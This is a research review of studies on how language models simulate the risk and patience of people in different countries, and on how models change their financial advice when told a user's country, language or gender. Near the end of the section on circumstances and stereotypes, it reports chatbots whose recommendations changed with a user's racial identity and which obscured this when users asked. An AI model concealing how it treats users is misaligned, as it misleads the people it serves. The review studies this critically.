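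The most accurate model was a version of Tulu 3, an open model based on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, that Ziaei had trained further on survey answers. It had a ratio of 0.50. Its ratios were between 0.70 and 0.87 for the five WEIRD countries, and ranged from 0.60 in China down to 0.16 in Ethiopia and 0.11 in Nigeria for the other seven. On a question about whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, it predicted "never" for all 1,544 people. Real Kenyans averaged 3.44 on the ten-point scale, where 1 means never.

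Those figures come from one specially trained model, but most of the others Ziaei tested also lost more variety outside the WEIRD countries. The original Llama model had ratios of 1.21 for WEIRD countries and 1.22 for the rest, so its simulated people varied slightly too much in both groups. The loss began in the first stage of post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and after which the ratios were 0.81 and 0.43. Later training on survey answers lowered them further, to 0.76 and 0.33. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 9B was the exception and showed almost no gap between the two groups.

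Even a good predictor should lose some variety. A sixty-word persona can't determine a person's answer, so a model that gives its best guess for everyone will give the same guess for many people who differ. Ziaei estimates that the best possible guesses from these personas would have a ratio of about 0.31. By that standard, the trained model varies its answers more than it needs to in Western countries. In Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, its ratio is below 0.31, and it ignores differences that the personas describe.

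The loss of variety also did little to improve accuracy. GPT-4o predicted the exact answer 52.8% of the time. Guessing the most common answer to each question for every respondent would have been right 52.6% of the time.

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 barely helped. It changed fewer than 4% of the trained model's answers and moved its ratio from 0.50 to 0.51. Ziaei also replaced a random 5% of the model's predictions with those of a different model. This raised the overall ratio to 0.62, but Nigeria's was still only 0.36.

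The same pattern may not hold for risk and patience. The GPS simulation does show a large loss of variety, but the loss was greater in rich countries than in poor ones, the reverse of what Ziaei found. Within a country, the simulated people had on average only 21% as many distinct risk scores as the real ones, and 42% as many distinct patience scores. These percentages probably overstate the loss somewhat, because the GPS fills in missing answers with estimates, which adds distinct values to the human data.

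The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. Counting distinct scores differs from measuring how far apart they are, since a population could use only two scores and still be spread across the whole scale. Ziaei's prompts were all in English, and on some of the questions a polite assistant will always prefer the same answer, whoever it is playing, because the alternatives are offensive. Neither answer is offensive when the choice is between 100 euros now and 154 in a year.

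### Giving the model more to work with

A longer description might help if a country's name and a few personal details aren't enough. In *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja tried this with six small societies, including the Hadza of Tanzania, the Tsimané of Bolivia and the Aché of Paraguay. They collected web pages about each society and had a model turn them into a profile of its economy, customs and values. They then had GPT-3.5 play a representative member of each society, which they call a synthetic cultural agent.

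The agents played two games about sharing money, 100 times for each possible offer. In one, a player decides how much of a day's wage to give to a stranger. When asked whether it would give nothing, the agent for the Machiguenga of Peru, who cooperate mainly within families, agreed 20% of the time, compared with 3% for the agent for the Aché, who share meat equally among households. In the other game, the stranger can reject the offer, which leaves both players with nothing. The Hadza agent rejected low offers more often than the Tsimané and Machiguenga agents, as real Hadza do.

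The profiles clearly changed the model's behavior, and some of the changes were in the right direction. The amounts were less accurate. Field researchers had recorded no rejections among the Tsimané or the Aché, while the agents given those profiles rejected many offers. Most agents also offered 60% more often than any other amount, which is more generous than real people were.

González Bonorino and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have been trained on the published experiments, in which case it could be repeating their results. Each society also has only one agent, so the differences among its 100 replies come from the model's randomness, not from differences between people. The method is also untested on risk aversion and patience, since neither game measures them.

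Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, had better evidence of accuracy. They first asked Google's Gemma 4 31B to answer as a typical human, and its values matched those of Catholic Europe. They then confirmed that naming a country moved the answers towards that country's real position, though the answers consistently stopped short of it.

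They then replaced the country's name with the values of people who live there. To simulate Ghana, they sampled Ghanaians from the World Values Survey and took their answers to the questions that best separate cultures, such as those about religion, authority and family. They turned each answer into a sentence about the person, gave the model those sentences, and had it answer other survey questions. They averaged the model's answers over many such people to get the prediction for Ghana.

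Across ten countries and twelve models, describing personas by their values usually predicted the national average with less error than naming the country or describing people by age, gender and education. The improvement was largest for countries that models have learned less about, such as Ghana. Adding nationality to the description made only a modest difference, so the values already contained most of the useful information about the country. A fairly small number of personas produced much of the improvement.

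The simulated answers still varied too little, so Abels and colleagues added a correction. Raising the temperature spreads the answers out, but it also tends to pull the average towards the middle of the scale. Suppose a model gives the answers 1 to 5 probabilities of 1%, 4%, 15%, 70% and 10%, for an average of 3.84. At a temperature of 2, the average drops to 3.58. The correction shifts probability back towards the higher answers until the average returns to 3.84. The standard deviation rises from 0.69 to 0.96. Abels and colleagues chose the temperature for each question using only the other questions. The corrected answers varied about as much as real people's.

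This method improves predictions for whole populations, but the paper doesn't claim that it predicts individuals. The paper also tests it only on the World Values Survey, where a person's answers about religion and authority are good predictors of their other values. Those answers may not predict how much a Ghanaian would pay for a 50% chance of 300 euros.

The improvement also depends on data from the country itself. The survey supplied the Ghanaians' values, so the model only had to work out how someone with those values would answer further questions. For risk and patience, a researcher would need a sample of Ghanaians who had already answered some questions about gambles and waiting. The model might then predict their answers to new ones, but the researcher would still have to survey people in Ghana first.

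## Does asking in the local language bring the answers closer to local attitudes?

In the studies so far, changing the language of questions about risk and waiting often changes a model's answers, sometimes enormously, but it doesn't reliably bring them closer to those of local people. The local language might help because the people who speak it write most of the text in it. Swedes write most of the text in Swedish, for example, so a model that reads a question in Swedish might draw on Swedish attitudes.

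### Future tense and patience

Grammar might also affect patience directly. English speakers usually mark the future with "will" or "going to," while German speakers can say the equivalent of "I go to the cinema tomorrow." In *The Effect of Language on Economic Behavior*, Chen (2013) proposed that people care more about the future when their language treats it like the present. He found that speakers of such languages save more, retire with more wealth, smoke less and are less often obese, even when compared with demographically similar people in the same country.

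The main objection is that related cultures aren't independent cases. Danish, Norwegian, Swedish and German all mark the future weakly, but they descend from one ancestral language, and their speakers share much of their history and religion. If something in that history made people patient, all four would fit the theory even if grammar had no effect. Comparing people within one country helps because they share the same laws and banks, but its language groups may still differ in culture. Chen, He and Riyanto, in *The Effect of Language on Economic Behavior*, a laboratory study with the same main title, note that many correlations support the theory but direct causal evidence is limited.

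### Delay choices in 22 languages

In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) looked for the same pattern in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They offered the models a choice between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number later, in 22 languages, ten of which mark the future weakly. The larger reward came one month to three years after the smaller one, with yearly interest of 5% to 200%. Because neither reward was immediate, present bias shouldn't have affected the choices.

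GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 22% of the time. A higher interest rate made it no more likely to wait, so its answers don't measure patience in any usual sense. GPT-4 responded to the interest rate, but it waited only 16% of the time, or 34.5% when it explained its reasoning first. The table converts GPT-4's estimated discount rates into the discount factor δ, with 95% confidence intervals.

| GPT-4 | Weak future marking | Strong future marking |
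|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.34 to 0.37 | 0.31 to 0.34 |
| Reasoning first | 0.42 to 0.45 | 0.40 to 0.43 |

GPT-4 was slightly more patient in languages that mark the future weakly, as Chen's theory predicts, though the intervals overlap when it reasons before answering. This difference between languages is tiny compared with the gap between GPT-4 and real people. When Goli and Singh asked in Danish and offered kroner, GPT-4 valued 100 kroner in a year at about 44 kroner today (δ ≈ 0.44), while two studies of Danes found values equivalent to about 78 and 80 kroner (δ ≈ 0.78 and 0.80).

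As with Chen's evidence, many of the languages are related. The ten include four Germanic languages, Finnish and its close relative Estonian, and Indonesian and Malay, which are nearly the same language. With Japanese and Mandarin, that makes about five independent cases. More samples in each language narrow the confidence intervals but don't add to that number. The ranking of languages also changed considerably between the two models, and again when GPT-4 reasoned before answering.

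GPT-4's written reasoning doesn't clearly support the theory either. In languages that mark the future strongly, GPT-4 was less patient and discussed risk and uncertainty about 20% less. Goli and Singh suggest that attitudes to risk may explain the difference in patience. But uncertainty is usually a reason to take the earlier reward, so we would expect GPT-4 to be more patient in the languages where it discussed uncertainty less.

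These early results come from 2023 models, and a larger test on mostly newer models didn't reproduce them. *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* simulated the Global Preferences Survey in eight runs. None reproduced the survey's correlation between a country's patience and how its language marks the future, and three showed a significant correlation in the opposite direction.

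### Gambles in four cities

The most direct evidence on risk comes from Song and colleagues, who gave GPT-4o and o1-mini the personas of people who had answered transport surveys in four cities. They estimated the risk coefficient r from the real and the simulated choices. The results below come from English prompts.

| City | Respondents | Real r | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 64 | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
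| Hong Kong | 997 | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |
| Dhaka | 101 | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Nanjing | 145 | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |

GPT-4o was more risk-averse than the real respondents in all four cities. The paper's abstract says both models were more risk-averse than people, but o1-mini was less risk-averse than respondents in Hong Kong.

Some of these gaps are very large. One Sydney gamble offers a 50% chance of 20 and otherwise pays 0.5, for an expected value of 10.25. The real r of 0.42 implies a certainty equivalent of about 7.3, while GPT-4o's r of 1.387 implies about 1.7. In Dhaka, the drivers' r implies switching to the wide gamble at the fourth of ten questions, while both models' r implies switching at the sixth.

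The Sydney list can't measure caution as strong as GPT-4o's. Anyone with an r above about 1.36 takes the sure amount in all nine questions, even when that amount is 1 and the gamble pays 6.35 on average. The same is true of the Hong Kong list, which differs only in scale. GPT-4o's averages of 1.387 and 1.620 therefore correspond to the same choices, and the difference between them is little evidence that it treats the two cities differently.

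GPT-4o's caution is odd because it was prompted to focus on comparing expected values, which should push r towards 0. It also had to answer without explaining itself, whereas o1-mini, a reasoning model, works through a problem before answering. If o1-mini did more of the calculation, it would be closer to risk-neutral whichever city the persona came from. Its answers would then be closer to those of the mildly cautious respondents in Sydney and Nanjing, but not cautious enough for Hong Kong, where people were the most cautious. Its better fit may therefore have little to do with better knowledge of the cities. Song and colleagues also found that the simulated values of r formed a similar bell curve in every city, while the real distributions differed in shape and sometimes had almost two peaks.

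None of the samples is representative of its country. The Dhaka respondents are all male taxi drivers without degrees, about 86% of the Nanjing respondents have a degree, and the Sydney sample is small and 80% male.

### English or Chinese?

Song and colleagues repeated the Hong Kong and Nanjing simulations with Chinese prompts because most of the real respondents had answered in Chinese. The last column shows how much further the Chinese result is from the real r.

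| Model and city | Real r | English prompt | Chinese prompt | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Hong Kong | 0.765 | 1.620 | 1.654 | 0.034 |
| GPT-4o, Nanjing | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.951 | 0.594 |
| o1-mini, Hong Kong | 0.765 | 0.509 | 0.390 | 0.119 |
| o1-mini, Nanjing | 0.130 | 0.229 | 0.250 | 0.021 |

The paper concludes that asking in Chinese consistently made the fit worse. All four differences go in that direction, but that would happen by chance about one time in sixteen if language had no systematic effect. Two of the differences are also negligible, because both values of r imply the same choices. For GPT-4o in Hong Kong, both mean refusing every gamble on the list, and for o1-mini in Nanjing, both mean switching to the wide gamble at the sixth question.

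The large effect was in GPT-4o's answers for Nanjing. The real respondents' r implies switching at the fifth question, while GPT-4o's implies switching at the sixth in English and the eighth in Chinese. In the remaining case, Hong Kong, o1-mini became bolder instead. So Chinese prompts didn't make the models more cautious in general, and there is no sign that they made either model more like the people it was playing.

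Song and colleagues suggest that the models learned mostly from English text and miss linguistic and cultural cues in Chinese. This could be part of the explanation, but it doesn't explain why o1-mini changed so little in Nanjing. GPT-4o may instead have been worse at comparing expected values in Chinese when it had to answer immediately. Researchers could separate the two explanations by dropping the instruction about expected values or letting GPT-4o reason first.

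Models from Chinese developers can also answer differently in the two languages. *Are LLMs Rational Investors?* (2024) translated financial risk questions from Chinese into English and found marked shifts in the answers of Qwen-14B and Xuanyuan-13B, though GLM4 did well on this test. More training in Chinese doesn't guarantee the same answer in both languages. The test measured only consistency, so it doesn't show which language brought the answers closer to those of Chinese investors.

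The Global Preferences Survey simulation also used GPT-4o mini with both English and local-language prompts. The model reproduced seven of the 35 published findings about countries in English, but only one in the local languages. The correlation between patience and national income was 0.25 in English, still far below the survey's figure, and −0.03 in the local languages. English did slightly worse on findings about individuals, reproducing 12 of 18 compared with 14 in the local languages. Some of these differences may come from the programming error with self-ratings of 0, which affected only the local-language run.

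### The price of an hour

The largest language effects come from a task about a user's time. *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) asked six models to decide for a user whether to accept money for waiting 60 minutes longer for an appointment. The table shows the offer, in euros, at which each model was as likely to accept as to refuse.

| Model | English | French | Dutch | Chinese |
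|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 6.14 | 1.72 | over 1,000 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.82 | 3.95 | 2.59 | 4.26 |
| GPT-4o | 5.32 | 7.40 | 10.88 | 4.76 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.95 | 90.32 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.09 | 16.34 | 29.99 | 5.94 |

Cedro and colleagues also varied the user's gender, the type of appointment and whether the model reasoned first, but language had by far the biggest effect. Llama's price stayed between 0.92 and 0.96 euros across the English variations but rose above 1,000 in Chinese.

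These prices don't measure patience alone, but they make it hard to believe that asking in a language brings the answers closer to its speakers' attitudes. If it did, switching to Chinese should move the models' prices in roughly the same direction. Instead, four prices rise and two fall, with Claude's dropping by almost half and Mixtral's rising more than a hundredfold. Cedro and colleagues point out that differences in the cost of living don't explain the pattern either. At least some of these answers are failures, since no one would plausibly want 1,000 euros for an hour in a waiting room.

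### Social norms and nuclear strikes

Asking in the local language does help somewhat on other subjects. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) had models predict how appropriate people in 16 societies would find everyday behaviours. Switching from English to the local language raised the correlation between predicted and actual differences among societies by 0.04 to 0.12, depending on the model. In English, the models had predicted differences that were too small, and the switch removed 22% to 69% of that shortfall.

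One possible reason for the better result is that this study used the wording that the real respondents had seen, while Goli and Singh had GPT translate their prompts and the Global Preferences Survey simulation relied mostly on Google for translation. Another is that people often discuss manners in their own language, but rarely write down what they would pay for a 50% chance of winning some money. The benefit also depends on the model. On questions about values, *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found that matching the language to the country mattered most for EuroLLM, a model trained mainly on European languages, while Qwen performed more evenly across combinations of language and country.

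The language in which a model reasons may matter more than the language of the question. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country on whether to attack a defenceless opponent. With the prompt still in English, an instruction to reason in Japanese cut the rate of recommended launches from 93% to 37%. The Japanese reasoning included moral costs and millions of lives, neither of which was in the prompt. Five models showed no language effect, but they recommended a launch in nearly every condition.

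If this also holds for gambles, a model that reads a question in Chinese but reasons in English would answer much as it does in English. That might be why o1-mini's answers hardly changed in Nanjing, but outsiders can't check because OpenAI hides the model's full reasoning. Newer models such as GPT-5.6 nearly always choose the option with the higher expected value in simple token games. They should give the same answer in any language, because the calculation doesn't change. Language is more likely to matter for a question with no formula, such as whether to move a year's wages into shares.

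## Does a model advise users differently when it knows their country?

A model often advises users differently when it knows their country, especially when it has to guess what they earn. Here the model decides or advises on behalf of a user, and the user's country is only one fact about them. With a country persona, the model would instead play someone from that country, such as a Kenyan.

An AI service can guess a user's country even if she doesn't name it. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) tested product recommendations from an AI search service. The user's network address determined which national market the service assigned her to, while the language of her question affected whether it tried to tailor the answer at all. Such guesses can be wrong, and *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) warns that language is an unreliable guide to which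 country's rules apply to a user.

### The price of an hour in 193 countries

In He and colleagues' study, the prompt names the country. The model acts as a personal assistant that makes every decision for a user who has just arrived at an appointment she has already paid for. She has no other plans that day and can get part of her money back by sitting in a waiting room for 60 minutes. The model is given one offer and answers only yes or no.

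The researchers tried 49 offers, from $1 to $25 in 50-cent steps, five times each per country, and repeated everything with two rewordings of the prompt. They used logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the yes and no answers, to find the offer at which the model switches from refusing to accepting. The table gives the average switching point in dollars.

| Model | Africa | South America | Asia | Oceania | North America | Europe |
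|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 16.8 | 16.1 | 15.1 | 15.3 | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 16.5 | 15.4 | 16.2 | 18.2 | 17.5 | 18.5 |
| Average | 7.5 | 8.7 | 8.8 | 9.2 | 9.3 | 12.2 |

All five models put the highest price on an hour of a European's time, and all but Mistral put the lowest on an hour of an African's. "North America" covers 23 countries, including those of Central America and the Caribbean, so its figure is weak evidence about the United States.

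The overall averages of $12.20 for Europe and $7.50 for Africa hide larger gaps in some models. Claude Haiku and Mistral set high prices for both regions, which raises both averages. Without them, the averages are about $7.20 for Europe and $2.70 for Africa. GLM's average price is almost six times as high for European users as for African users, and the true gap may be wider. Its African average is so close to the lowest offer that it must have accepted nearly every offer for most African users, and it might have accepted less than a dollar.

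### Income or patience?

To see what the prices vary with across countries, He and colleagues compared them with three national figures: GDP per person adjusted for local prices, average household income or consumption per day, and a patience score from the INTRA team's *Universal Time Preference*. For each figure, the table shows the share of the variation in prices between countries that a straight-line fit explains, averaged over the wordings.

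| Model | GDP per person | Household income | Patience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 82% | 30% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54% | 84% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 29% | 39% | 16% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 9% | 24% | 7% |

Household income explains over 80% of the variation for DeepSeek and GLM, while patience explains less than 30% for every model (DeepSeek's 29.7% rounds to 30%). The three columns cover different sets of countries. Among the 83 countries with all three figures, patience explains somewhat more, 37% for DeepSeek and 36% for GLM, but income still explains about 80%.

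Income probably accounts for most of the variation in DeepSeek's prices that patience seems to explain. Patience correlates with national income at 0.63 in the Global Preferences Survey, and DeepSeek's prices correlate with household income at about 0.9. If the prices depended only on income, they would still correlate with patience at about 0.9 × 0.63 = 0.57, or 32% of the variation. This is only a rough check, because He and colleagues used different measures of income and patience, but the result is close to what they found.

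The direction of the differences doesn't suggest that the models are responding to patience either. If patient people mind a wait less, an assistant should accept smaller refunds for them, yet the models require the largest refunds for users in Europe, where people are relatively patient. An hour in a waiting room also isn't really a test of patience in the economist's sense, since someone can be willing to invest for thirty years and still hate queues. The models' answers seem to track how rich a country is more than how patient its people are.

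He and colleagues also looked for regions where models price time lower than GDP would predict. DeepSeek and GLM did so for every South American country with GDP data, under all three wordings. Across the five models, only 24% of South American countries and 28% of Asian ones were above the predicted price, compared with about half in Europe and Africa. The researchers conclude that models undervalue time in Asia and South America. But GDP includes investment and government spending that don't reach household budgets. Household income fits the prices from DeepSeek and GLM much better, and the researchers didn't repeat the regional test with it, so the undervaluation may come partly from using GDP as the benchmark.

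### Problems with the prices

The results for three of the models depend heavily on wording. Mistral's continental averages were between $9 and $18 with two of the prompts, but its price was $25 in all 193 countries with the third. Claude Haiku also reached $25 in most countries with that prompt. GPT-5.4 Mini's prices were nearly the same everywhere when the user "is located in" a country, but clearly different when the user "lives in" it. "Is located in" could describe a tourist, but that can't fully explain the difference, because the model also distinguished between countries when the prompt just listed the user's location. Only DeepSeek and GLM were steady across prompts, so the evidence for a strong link with income comes from two models, both from Chinese developers.

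The limits of $1 and $25 also distort the averages, since the researchers recorded any switching point outside that range as one of the limits. Some of the numbers are noisy too. In a preliminary test, Mistral's price for a user in Afghanistan was $12.30 with 20 evenly spaced offers, $20.80 with 49 and $15.00 with 100, although the number of offers shouldn't matter because the model sees one at a time. Cedro and colleagues, who developed the method, found that models could accept €1 for a ten-hour wait and refuse €1,000 for no wait, so a switching point is not always a sensible judgment about the user's time.

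A more basic problem is that every offer was in US dollars. If prices in one country are a third of those in another, $2 in the first buys as much as $6 in the second. A model that adjusted for this would accept fewer dollars for the user in the cheaper country, even if it valued both users' time equally. Offers in local currency, scaled to local prices, would show how much of the gap remains.

### The same investor in ten countries

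While He and colleagues told the models nothing about the user's finances, Chawla, Bhutada and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI for Finance*, gave eight models most of what a financial adviser would ask for. Their 1,720 investor profiles list 16 features, including age, income, debts, dependants and investment experience. A formula gives points for each feature, and the total is the investor's risk score, from −14 for the most cautious to 28 for the boldest. The profiles also include the investor's country and gender, which earn no points. The models had to work out the score, so any effect of country or gender on their scores counts as an error.

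The shifts by country were small, although the abstract reports significant shifts by country and gender and says that they violate financial regulations. The largest gap between two countries' averages was 1.0 point on the 42-point scale, in GPT-4o, which gave Indonesians 11.96 and Chinese 10.94. In the other seven models, the largest gap was between 0.4 and 0.8 points. Nigeria ranked only fifth of the ten countries in GPT-4o's averages, although the abstract says that the model gives Nigerians higher scores. Five other models did give Nigerians their highest scores, by narrow margins. Chawla and colleagues had expected any stereotype to lower Nigerians' scores, because many people in Nigeria have no access to banks.

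Gender made no consistent difference. Women scored higher in some countries and men in others, with gaps occasionally above one point. Some of these averages appear to come from only 20 profiles, so much of the variation may be noise.

The models rated cautious investors of every nationality as too tolerant of risk, and this error was far larger than any effect of the investor's country. Cautious investors should have scored about −5, but the models' averages were 7 to 13 points too high. GPT-4o mini gave them 7.7 on average, which would put a cautious client in the "moderate" group.

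But a formula that ignores country isn't necessarily neutral between countries. This one adds 2 points for an income above $100,000 and subtracts 1 for an income below $50,000. It does the same for liquid wealth above $500,000 and below $100,000. A Nigerian professional who lives comfortably by local standards can easily fall below both lower limits. She then scores six points less than an American above both upper limits, even if each can buy the same amount in their own country. This gap is six times the largest country effect that Chawla and colleagues found.

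### Naming a country in questions about delay and gambles

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, found that none of twelve models changed its choices between earlier and later payments when the prompt named a different location. They present the work as research on assistants, but their prompts give the model a persona, telling it that it is "a human living in" Iran, the USA or Europe. The models chose between 20 cents in four weeks and an amount in one week that fell from 20 cents to 13 in one-cent steps. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 Mini, became less patient when the prompt described a national disaster.

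These questions could hardly have revealed a difference between countries. Waiting three weeks to get 20 cents instead of 19 earns about 5%, which compounds to over 140% a year. Anyone with a steady yearly discount factor δ above 0.41 should wait. The typical student in the INTRA survey had a δ of about 0.84, so patient and fairly impatient populations should both switch at the same question. The amounts are also the same for everyone and involve no working time, so a model has little reason to consider local wages, as it might when estimating what an hour of someone's time is worth.

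In a companion paper on risk, *Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues gave ten models a list of gambles with personas from the USA and Europe, among others. They don't discuss whether answers differed between those two places. They report that Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner were more cautious when told they were women, while Grok-3 may have been less cautious. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini stayed close to the expected value whatever the persona.

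### Circumstances and stereotypes

Good advice can differ between two countries even if the users have the same attitude to risk. Suppose two savers each have 100 and a risk coefficient r of 2, and can make an investment that is equally likely to turn the 100 into 140 or 75. One lives in a country without unemployment benefits and may have to live on her savings if she loses her job. For her, the investment has a certainty equivalent of 97.7, which is less than the 100 she already has, so she should keep the cash. The other can count on 100 in benefits if she loses her job, so investing would leave her with either 240 or 175 in total. Her certainty equivalent is 202.4, compared with 200 if she doesn't invest, so she should take the risk.

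Inflation can also change an assistant's advice without any change in how patient it assumes users are. Suppose a user can take 100 now or 154 in a year. If prices rise by 50% in that year, the 154 will buy only about what 103 buys today. An assistant that recommends taking the money now in that country and waiting in a country with stable prices may be assuming that users in both are equally patient. Wages matter when a decision takes up working time, and local prices matter whenever an amount is in a foreign currency. Models can also respond sensibly to personal circumstances. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026), three models took more risk for wealthier and younger investors and much less for people who had never invested.

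Stereotyping is easiest to see when the circumstances are fixed and the advice still changes. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) asked four models what starting salary a user should request for a job in Denver. The job, city and year were the same, so local wages couldn't explain any difference. The models tended to recommend more for self-described expatriates than for self-described refugees, and often less for women than for men. Of the 400 pairs of groups the researchers compared, 28% differed significantly. Such differences can also affect how much risk people take with their pay. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) found that models were less likely to suggest negotiating for equity such as stock options when the candidate was a woman.

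The cases are harder when the model doesn't know a user's circumstances and guesses them from the user's group. Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, had GPT-4o advise invented Indian users and estimate their finances. Its estimates had correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9 with GDP per person in the user's state. But it also estimated, before any advice, that men had 60% more resources than otherwise identical women. Its advice more often steered women towards cautious saving and men towards investing and business. Mahajan reports that naming the user's district shrinks the gap in resources after the advice to 7.9%, though the averages in the paper's table still show men about 47% ahead.

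A guess based on national income can be wrong for the person asking even if it is correct on average. In a poor country, someone who pays for appointments in advance and has an AI assistant to manage them probably earns more than most people there. Guessing her attitude to risk from her country is even less reliable, because country explains only about 9% of the variation in risk-taking between individuals.

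Whether accepting a lower price for a user's time harms her depends on how the offers are set. If a clinic offers everyone $4 for an hour's wait, GLM will usually accept for a user in Africa and refuse for one in Europe, and the African user may be glad of the money. But if clinics learn that assistants accept less for African users, they can offer those users less for the same wait. He et al. take no position on which treatment is fair, but want users to be told clearly how models differ.

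Researchers could separate circumstances from stereotypes by stating the user's income, savings and local prices and changing only the country. Any remaining difference in advice would need another reason, such as taxes or the safety net. He and colleagues didn't run this version. Chawla and colleagues came closer by supplying the user's finances, and found that country then made little difference. But they used other models and a task with a fixed formula, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

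Treating everyone the same isn't always right either. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 took equal treatment of groups as the standard. A model could pass such tests by ignoring differences between countries in unemployment benefits and inflation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, had models decide whether a group difference was relevant before they answered. In 28 of 40 combinations of model and test, this was the best of five methods at getting models to recognise justified differences. None of the tests involved financial advice.

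A user can correct a wrong guess about her income only if she knows the assistant made one. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, found that chatbots' recommendations changed with the user's racial identity, but that their replies obscured this when users asked about it.

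## Where does a model's risk attitude come from?

A language model could get its risk attitude at either of two stages of training. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, partly by using people's ratings of its answers. The main possible causes of a model's risk attitude would have different observable effects.

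| Possible cause | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Mix of training text | The base model already has the attitude, and it resembles that of the people who wrote most of the text |
| Human raters | The attitude appears once developers train on ratings, and it moves towards the raters' own |
| Training for caution | More safety training makes a model more risk-averse |
| Training in mathematics and reasoning | Choices move towards the higher expected value, whether the model was cautious or bold before |

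Experiments support the last two causes. The first two are conjecture, because nobody seems to have tested them directly on risk or patience.

### Does each model have a "risk persona"?

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, a paper presented at the American Economic Association's 2026 meeting, tested 50 models in five ways, 100 times each. The models had to:

- say whether they were risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving
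- rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, as in the Global Preferences Survey
- bet any part of $10, with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times as much
- choose one of six gambles, from a certain 28 to an even chance of 70 or 2
- divide $100 between a stock market fund and government bonds, on a scale from 0 to 10

Each dollar bet in the third test gains 15.5 cents on average, so a risk-neutral model would bet all $10. The 50 models bet $4.34 on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bet the most, $9.56, and two of Google's small Gemma 2 models bet nothing.

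Ouyang and colleagues conclude that each model has a stable "risk persona." Within a single test, the models' risk attitudes were fairly stable. When the researchers multiplied the amounts in the fund test by 100, the original ranking of the models explained 95% of the variation in the new one. It explained 51% for the bet and 45% for the six gambles.

The persona is much less consistent from one test to another. A model seems to have a steady way of answering each kind of question rather than a single attitude to risk. The paper's regressions link the models' self-descriptions to their choices, but the averages in its main table show almost no correlation between the bet and the six gambles across the 50 models (about −0.06). Baichuan2 7B, a Chinese model, rated its willingness to take risks at 0 but bet $5.90, while Gemma 2 2B rated itself at 7 and bet nothing.

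### Training for good behaviour

Ouyang and colleagues then further trained five models on up to 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers, such as a refusal to explain how to build a bomb. They looked most closely at Mistral 7B, a French model that started with the weakest ethical training. The table shows its average answers.

| Extra training | Self-rating (0–10) | Bet out of $10 | Gamble chosen (1 safest, 6 riskiest) | Share in the fund (0–10) |
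|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 | $5.65 | 4.50 | 5.84 |
| Harmless | 6.27 | $3.62 | 4.05 | 5.40 |
| Helpful | 7.02 | $4.71 | 2.00 | 6.92 |
| Honest | 6.03 | $3.77 | 2.00 | 6.26 |
| All three | 4.05 | $1.05 | 2.00 | 3.49 |

Training on all three kinds of example together made Mistral more cautious on every test. If the chooser has only the $10, the fall in the bet corresponds to a rise in the risk coefficient r from about 0.12 to 0.6, a large change by human standards. Training on one kind at a time had mixed effects. Training on helpfulness alone or honesty alone raised the share that Mistral put in the fund, which doesn't fit the paper's claim that such training "systematically" increases risk aversion.

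Across the five models, a score ten percentage points higher on the ethical test questions was associated with a bet about $0.81 lower and a fund share about 0.26 points lower. The paper's headline figure of a 2% to 8% fall in risk-taking comes from this estimate, which uses over 2,000 answers per test but only five models. GPT-4o, which already answered more than 90% of the ethical questions correctly, hardly changed.

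Some of Mistral's apparent caution may come from damage done by the training. When the stakes rose to $100 and $1,000, the fully trained version bet nothing every time. Under the constant relative risk aversion formula, even an extremely cautious person bets a little when the odds are favourable, so a bet of zero looks more like a fixed reply than a preference. The fully trained version's score on a sentiment recognition test also fell from 70% to 17%, and it forecast almost no change in investment whichever large American company's earnings call it read. A copy trained on the same number of ethically neutral conversations would show how much of the effect comes from ethics, but the paper's main comparisons don't include one.

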